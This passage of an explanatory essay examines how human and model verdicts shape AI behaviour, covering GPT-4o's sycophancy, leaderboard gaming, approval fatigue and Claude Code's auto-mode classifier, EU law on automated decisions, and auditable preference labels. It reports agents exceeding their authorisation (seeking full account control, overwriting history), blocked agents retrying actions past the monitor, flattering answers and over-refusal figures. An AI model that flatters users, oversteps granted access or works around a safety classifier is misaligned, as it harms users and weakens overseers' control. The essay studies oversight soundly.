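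Press reports describe a clearer warning than OpenAI's account, which says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says that a version labelled "HH" won the trial because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, staff expressed doubts, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user data.

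OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trial results look good. In effect, a few people who examine a model's behaviour closely can now overrule quick verdicts from many users.

### What caused the flattery

The thumbs reward is a plausible cause, since Williams and colleagues had already found that models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to flatter and manipulate. But the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included fresher training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law cites another possible contributor, a system message launched with the update that an OpenAI model designer said had unintended effects.

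Some of the trouble may also have started before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders received many puzzling emails in March from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. These emails are a reason not to blame everything on a reward that OpenAI introduced in April, although they can't establish when or why the model changed.

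OpenAI could test the explanation by training one copy of GPT-4o with the thumbs reward and another without it, leaving everything else the same. It has published no such comparison. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had released only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

The failure of the trial is better established than the cause of the flattery. Users approved of a model that OpenAI withdrew four days after starting to release it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the matter, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should bring the signal closer to users' considered verdicts, because people may later regret following an answer they enjoyed.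 But a rating given weeks later is harder to use in training, because it covers hundreds of answers and doesn't show which of them were good.

### Public votes as a target

Developers also tuned models to verdicts the public gave outside the developers' own products. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of about two million contests between models on the voting site Chatbot Arena (also known as the LMSYS Arena). They found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

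Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if nobody trains on the votes. If the versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ, the developer is also selecting for whatever Arena voters like, much as best-of-n sampling selects for whatever a reward model scores highly.

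Training on Arena data has a larger effect. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar material, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They conclude that developers were fitting models to the Arena instead of making them better in general. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. Their experiment shows how much a developer could gain this way, but not how much any particular company did gain.

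### Approval fatigue

Claude Code used to ask users for approval before most actions that changed a file or ran a command. By March 2026 users were accepting 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and by August they were accepting 97%. People who see the same kind of request dozens of times a day stop reading it, which researchers call *approval fatigue*.

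Many users had gone further and stopped the requests from appearing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking.

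Even a user who reads the request may learn little from it. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of the reports.

If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests are probably routine, and points instead to the fact that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. Users reject a plan by choosing to keep planning and telling Claude what to change, so many of these rejections are probably requests for a revision.

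Surveys and models of oversight support the same conclusion but don't establish how large the problem is. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the stakes, and they advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users now oversee the agent while it works instead of approving each action beforehand.

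Fatigue also means that asking for approval more often can make oversight worse, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from simulations. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, four of them dangerous. If a fresh reviewer sees only the ten riskiest, which include three of the dangerous ones, and catches 80% of the dangerous actions they see, they stop 2.4 on average. If the reviewer has to check all 100, starts clicking by habit and catches only 15% of the dangerous ones, they stop 0.6 on average.

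### What the classifier decides

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview on the Team plan. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. By late September, the current version of Claude Code started in auto mode, as Aleinikov noted in *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026). Anthropic's documentation, *Permission modes*, confirms that this now applies to interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except for organisations under US health-privacy rules. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

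An action goes through these steps:

1. The program checks the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would allow almost any code to run.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without further review, since the user can inspect and undo such edits later.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and anything that reaches the network.
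4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent learns which rule it broke and looks for another way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's past and proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not sway the classifier towards approval, for instance by including a claim that the user had already agreed to an action. Farquhar and colleagues had warned of the same risk in training.

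Anthropic tested other inputs for the classifier. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the classifier worse at spotting overreach. Showing it only the actions, without the user's messages, let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. One drawback of the chosen design is that if the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

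Its instructions list many actions to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging or releasing software to the public. They also list exceptions. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action, and by default it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. In one case, an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to obtain a role with full control of the account. The classifier blocked it because the role went far beyond the request.

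Users can tighten or loosen these limits in conversation, though loosening takes more precision. After a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code until the user lifts the ban. Writing "you can force-push" is not enough to allow a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. The user also has to name the branch, and the permission normally covers one action. A ban can also disappear in a long session if the program shortens the conversation and drops the message that contained it.

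### Why a forecast of the click would not help

The classifier decides in the user's place, but it isn't designed to predict what the user would click. Users approve 97% of requests, so a program that approved everything would predict their clicks with 97% accuracy without protecting anyone. Some researchers have built systems that learn from a user's past permission decisions, and these would also learn to approve the kinds of requests that users had stopped reading.

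Anthropic aims for something closer to the considered verdict by basing approval on what the user authorised. Nobody collects that verdict during ordinary work, so there is no large set of labels to train or test the classifier on. Rules partly make up for the missing labels, and they make the classifier's decisions less a prediction about one user and more a policy that Anthropic sets for all users. By default, for example, the classifier should never approve sending a user's secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

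### Testers and the classifier on the same commands

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the classifier the same commands.

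The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic's figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. A system that perfectly predicted these testers' clicks and acted on them would have approved 910 of the 1,053.

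The testers became less vigilant as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests, or they may not have cared much, since losing practice files in someone else's test environment would not have hurt them. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the request.

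In an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background approved or refused 18 plainly worded actions by a simulated assistant. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond its task. Short sessions and readable requests probably explain much of the difference from Anthropic's 13.6%, although the kinds of action also differed. Anthropic's figure comes from paid testers approving technical commands in bulk, so it does not measure how well people can review an agent's actions under good conditions.

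The study also measured only one kind of error, failing to stop a command that should be stopped. A classifier that refused everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. Interpreting the 89% therefore requires knowing how often the classifier blocks harmless actions, and the best published figures on that are from March.

### When the danger depends on consent

For the March tests, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached.

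| Version | Wrong refusals of ordinary actions | Wrong approvals of overreaching actions |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| First check, then reasoning about whatever it flags | 0.4% | 17% |

The first check gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second check reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them. This reduces wrong refusals from 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. Anthropic accepted the added risk in return for far fewer interruptions.

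The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample consists of actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Human reviewers had caught some of these actions, which makes the sample a poor basis for claiming that the classifier beats people.

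In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

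This weakness limits what the August study can show. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a reviewer could reject them without working out what the user had wanted. Real overreach is often a command that would be fine if the user had asked for it. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands and 17% of the real cases. These figures are not directly comparable, because the classifier may have improved between March and August, but auto mode has to do the harder task of recognizing real overreach every day. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode let through 81% of the overreaching actions, in part because edits to project files skip the classifier.

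Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the user did before. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed each action. The August study compares auto mode with approving prompts out of habit, which is probably what most people did, so it isn't evidence that auto mode is better than careful review. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

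### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

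Unlike the testers' sessions, these were real projects with real stakes. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who tried auto mode early may have worked more carefully or on safer tasks. The way Anthropic selected the sessions could also matter. If a session can be flagged for an attempt that the classifier blocked, the auto-mode group contains many sessions in which nothing bad happened, and its rate of harm will look low. Anthropic does not say how often sessions of each kind were flagged, so the figures do not give the rate of harm across all sessions.

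The comparison also depends on not treating every click of approval as evidence that the user wanted the action. In the manual sessions, users had often approved the actions that the model later counted as unrequested harm. Anthropic is probably right to count these actions, given what its testers approved, but the judgement that users had not really wanted them is a model's prediction.

### What people still review

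Customers' accounts suggest that experienced users keep some decisions for themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which Anthropic published to promote the feature, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each code review before it goes to a colleague. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking every action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, because he is still responsible for what happens. A manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

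These people review a few actions and can give each one some attention, as Christiano's overseers would with their ten cases a day. However, they choose cases by stakes, while Christiano's overseers would get theirs at random, by coin flip. Reviewing by stakes prevents more harm per hour of review, but it doesn't reveal mistakes among the actions that looked safe enough to leave to the classifier.

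Auto mode has a similar gap in how it returns decisions to the user. It goes back to asking for approval after repeated blocks, so users see actions that the classifier refused but rarely those it wrongly approved. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions contained a block and took this as evidence that the classifier was useful. It might be, but a block can also be a wrong refusal, and the count does not include dangerous actions that got through. Handing a flagged action to a person does not guarantee a good decision either. In one arm of Yan's study, a model referred every overreaching action to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

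Retrying a blocked action gives the classifier another chance to approve it by mistake. Anthropic tells a blocked agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the refusal, and the agent usually complies. If it tried three versions of the same overreaching action, each with an independent 17% chance of approval, at least one would be approved 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks an action once will probably block it again. The calculation still shows why the limit on consecutive blocks matters, and why an error rate per action understates the risk from a persistent agent.

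As auto mode spreads, its performance also becomes harder to measure. Some of the 52 test cases existed because an employee had read a prompt and refused the action. Auto mode is now the default inside Anthropic too, so employees see fewer prompts and will refuse fewer actions. The company could replace those verdicts by sending a random sample of approved actions to reviewers who have time to examine each action and the conversation that led to it. Its published accounts describe a model regrading flagged sessions but don't mention such a sample.

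## Law and published documents: who answers for a predicted verdict

Suppose auto mode approves a command that wipes a customer database. The programmer never saw the request, Anthropic wrote the rules, and a model applied them. Whether anyone answers for the loss depends on whether the customer can find out whose judgement led to it, learn the reason for that judgement, contest it, and hold someone responsible. The same questions apply to verdicts used to train a model.

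| Source of the verdict | Whose judgement? | What reason? | How to contest it? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | That person, if a record links them to it | They can explain, if someone asks soon enough | Ask them again, or ask someone else | The developer that hired them, or the user who clicked |
| A reward model | A blend of many raters | None, only a number | Add new labels and retrain | The developer |
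| An AI judge with written principles | Whoever wrote the principles, and the judge's makers | The principle, and any reasoning the judge wrote | Argue with the principle or its application | The developer that chose both |
| Self-critique | Whoever wrote the principles, and the model itself | The principle and the critique | As for an AI judge, though the judge changes during training | The developer |

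In principle, the first row is the best. If someone had asked the contractor who approved the leap-year program for a reason, the contractor would have answered "I tried 1 March to 10 March", and the gap in the testing would have been obvious. A reward model's score for the same program gives no such clue.

In practice, nobody asks raters to explain their verdicts. Raters usually work through vendors, a dataset may identify them only by number, and by the time a fault appears they have forgotten the case. A tired user who approves a command without reading it has no reason to give. Some anonymity is also useful, because a policy that cannot identify its raters cannot target the susceptible ones. A developer can keep verdicts traceable and raters anonymous to the policy by storing their identities in a separate record that the policy cannot access.

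Written reasons have a different weakness, because they may not have caused the verdict. In Constitutional AI, for example, the large models revised their responses almost as well without writing critiques first.

### When a score counts as a decision

European data protection law has already dealt with a company that made predictions and left the decisions to others. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

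The main ruling on what counts as a decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice. It is usually called the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA gave her her score and a rough outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

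OQ complained to the data protection authority in Hesse, which rejected the complaint, and she appealed. The German court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU went through three conditions:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The judges read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability.
- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** The judges looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, which was automatic, and not at what happened afterwards in the bank.
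- **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The score counts as a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, so SCHUFA can lawfully produce such scores only under one of the exceptions in Article 22.

The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would be unable to get the explanation she had a right to. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the scoring worked.

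As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. That finding is harder to make than it looks. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may be following the score, or they may be examining each file and usually agreeing with it. A better test would be to give staff some files with altered scores and see whether their decisions follow the altered scores. Anthropic tested users' attention in much the same way with planted commands.

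The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. According to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, the proposal would replace a general ban on automated decisions with easier conditions for making them. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported on 22 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position but the European Parliament had not. Negotiations cannot begin until Parliament does, so the existing text of Article 22 still applies.

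### From loans to approvals

SCHUFA's score and a reward model's score both predict one case from how people behaved in similar ones, and both may come from a company that leaves the final step to somebody else. But Article 22 protects people from decisions about them, and a reward model's score for a date program is not about a person.

A bad answer from a chatbot is also much harder to trace than a refused loan. OQ's refusal involved one applicant and one score, whereas a chatbot's answer depends on many thousands of labels, and removing any one would rarely change it. A right to contest individual labels would therefore achieve little. People would need a way to contest the instructions, principles or weights that shaped all the labels.

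The ruling is more relevant when an agent's actions affect people. For example, an employer's agent might rank job applicants and draft rejections, which a permission classifier then approves for sending. No person is involved, and automated recruitment is one of the GDPR's examples of a decision that Article 22 covers. It makes no difference to the rejected applicant that one model proposed the email and another approved it.

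If a manager clicks "approve" on each batch of rejections without reading it, the employer could argue that a person made the decision. The reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the ranking may be the real decision if the manager never departs from it. However, the CJEU did not settle this case, because it was worried about a gap between separate companies, and here the employer runs the whole process.

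A system that learns from a user's past permission decisions to predict what they would approve could be profiling under the GDPR, which defines the term to include using personal data to predict someone's preferences or behaviour. Article 22 would still apply only if the resulting action affected that user significantly. Sending a large payment might have such an effect, but deleting a temporary file would not.

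### What human oversight has to include

The EU's AI Act starts from the design of the system. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI, which includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring (listed in the Act's Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (under Annex I). An ordinary coding agent is in neither group. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

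- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or reverse it;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. A provider could apparently let a classifier approve routine actions, as long as people can monitor and override it. But the classifier can't be the overseer, because the article requires oversight by "natural persons", meaning human beings.

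The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the planted commands, so two such reviewers would stop about 25% if their lapses were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, because the same dull requests tire both of them. Telling reviewers about automation bias doesn't guarantee that they will resist it, so an organisation that wants to know whether its oversight works has to test its reviewers on cases with known errors.

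None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies Article 14 to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

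### Published principles and unpublished rewards

Neither Article 14 of the EU AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR requires developers to disclose which answers they reward in training. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily publish some of this information in documents about how their models should behave.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses it to produce training data and rank responses, so it guides predicted verdicts as well as describing the results Anthropic wants. The constitution names its lead authors, so a reader who dislikes a principle knows whom to argue with, whereas a reward model's preference for jargon has no named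 author. The author list also includes several Claude models, so some of the judgement behind the principles may come from a machine.

In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the document, a long text about its values, in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had used it in training. Anthropic had therefore trained a public model on principles it had not yet officially published.

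OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI has placed it in the public domain, along with a set of prompts for testing models against it, and says it will regularly publish new versions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the changes made on 18 August 2026, which included clearer principles for conversations with teenagers, guidance on questions that rest on false premises, and a new section on being clear about what the model can do. Someone who thinks a model has become worse can check whether the rules changed too.

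Developers could also publish the instructions they give raters. OpenAI printed excerpts from its labellers' instructions with the InstructGPT paper, but developers seldom publish current ones. Without the instructions, an outsider who sees a bad answer cannot tell whether the raters were told to prefer answers like it, misunderstood their instructions, or never saw a similar answer.

When GPT-4o became flattering in April 2025, OpenAI's published Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic. Users could therefore point out that ChatGPT was breaking OpenAI's own rule, and OpenAI could hardly reply that flattery was a matter of taste. But the Spec did not mention that the new version had a reward based on thumbs ratings, or how much weight that reward had. The public learned about the reward only when OpenAI explained the failure.

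### Letting the public write the principles

A constitution can name its writers and still give no one else a say in it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried drafting one with the public in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. That is about 35 votes each, so a typical participant voted on only about 3% of the statements.

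The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, which shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test.

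This is good evidence that public principles don't have to make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the public was in control. The researchers still chose the participants, removed some statements, merged others and set the level of support a statement needed. Voting also works best for principles that most people share. When participants split over whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, the researchers left the issue out, so the model's answer had to come from something other than the public's principles.

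OpenAI tried a more modest form of consultation in 2025. It asked over 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers and found that their preferences mostly matched the Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. Participants could influence the document, but OpenAI made the final decision and so remained responsible for it.

### From a principle to a label

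Whoever writes the principles, a model has to apply them, and it can produce a bad label from a good principle, much as auto mode's classifier misread what users had authorised. *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, a 2025 paper by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, tested twelve leading models in situations where principles conflict. It found over 70,000 cases in which the models behaved very differently from one another, and AI judges often disagreed about whether an answer complied with the specification. If the judges cannot agree on what a published document requires, the public cannot learn from it which answers training rewards.

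In October 2026 a proposal from the University of California, Irvine tried to make this step open to inspection. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, break the judge's task into parts and store the result of each:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, fills in a form about the user's request. It notes the topic, whether the request has an educational, historical or fictional purpose, and whether it asks for a method or for ordered steps.
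2. The model also fills in a form about each answer, such as whether it refuses and whether it contains useful information.
3. Eight hand-written rules turn the forms into a verdict on each answer. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.
4. The answer with the better verdict becomes the preferred one. If the verdicts tie, or no rule applies, the pair gets no label.

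Anyone with the stored forms and rules can work out the label again without running the model. Suppose a user asks how armies used chlorine gas in the First World War, and one answer explains while the other refuses. The model marks the topic as sensitive and the purpose as historical. The label then depends on one entry in the form:

| Does the request ask for a method or steps? | Verdict on explaining | Verdict on refusing | Preferred answer |
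|---|---|---|---|
| No | Helpful compliance | Unjustified refusal | The explanation |
| Yes | Harmful compliance | Justified refusal | The refusal |

Here a critic can argue that the request did not ask for steps, or that it did but the rule is too strict. With an ordinary AI judge, the critic could say only that the label seems wrong.

A program that tests logical consistency confirmed that no two rules can give the same answer different verdicts. No rule matches 476 of the 5,120 possible ways to fill in the forms. The method produced labels for 465 of 481 pairs of answers, and recomputing them from the records gave the same labels every time.

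The forms were less reliable. Lyu and Rahmani compared the entries about requests with the majority view of six people on 200 prompts. Their figures imply that the model marked 73 prompts as asking for ordered steps, and that the majority agreed on only 30. In the example above, that mistake would reverse the label. For eight prompts, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of filling in the form. All eight were among the 22 prompts marked as harmful and about self-harm, so the method lost over a third of a group where labels matter a great deal. Nobody checked the entries about answers against human judgement.

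The researchers also used the same model as an ordinary AI judge, giving it the rules in plain sentences and asking directly for a verdict. On 443 pairs where both methods chose a winner, they made opposite choices 93 times (21%). Both methods used the same model and the same policy behind the rules, so an outsider could not have predicted the labels from a published list of rules. Without human labels for these pairs, we can't tell which method was right more often.

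Lyu and Rahmani then used DPO to train five copies of Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, on each set of labels.

| Share of prompts the trained model refused | Recorded derivations | Direct AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 40.5% | 45.6% |
| Toxic requests | 85.0% | 84.8% |

The recorded method led to about five points fewer wrong refusals, with no detectable difference on toxic requests. This is encouraging, but the pairs were selected using the recorded method's own labels, which may have favoured it. The measure of refusal was also crude. It looked for typical phrases near the start of an answer, and a length limit cut off most answers to the harmless requests, so some of the extra answers may not have been useful.

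The proposal would help with two of the four questions, since it records a reason and gives critics something specific to contest. It doesn't specify who is responsible, and the judgement in the forms still comes from a model whose training is hard to inspect. Lyu and Rahmani did not test whether these records help auditors find more mistakes.

Developers could keep similar records for human verdicts. If the contractor's software had stored the dates used to test the program, a reviewer could have seen that 29 February was not among them. The record would also have remained available after the contractor had forgotten the case or left the job.

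### Who gets the blame

The person who gets blamed can be different from the person who is legally responsible, and research on other kinds of automation suggests that small changes in a person's role affect how much blame they get. Edmond Awad and others asked people about hypothetical crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. If only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, but if both did, people blamed the human more than the machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

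In a laboratory experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, people who handed over an entire decision that affected others escaped blame more easily if they gave it to a machine than if they gave it to another person.

Neither experiment involved a permission classifier, and the people judging a programmer who loses a customer's data may be less forgiving than study participants. But if the results carry over, a user who clicks "approve" on an agent's mistake will get more of the blame than one who left the decision to auto mode, even if neither looked at the command. A company could then protect itself by keeping an approval button that it knows people press without reading the command.
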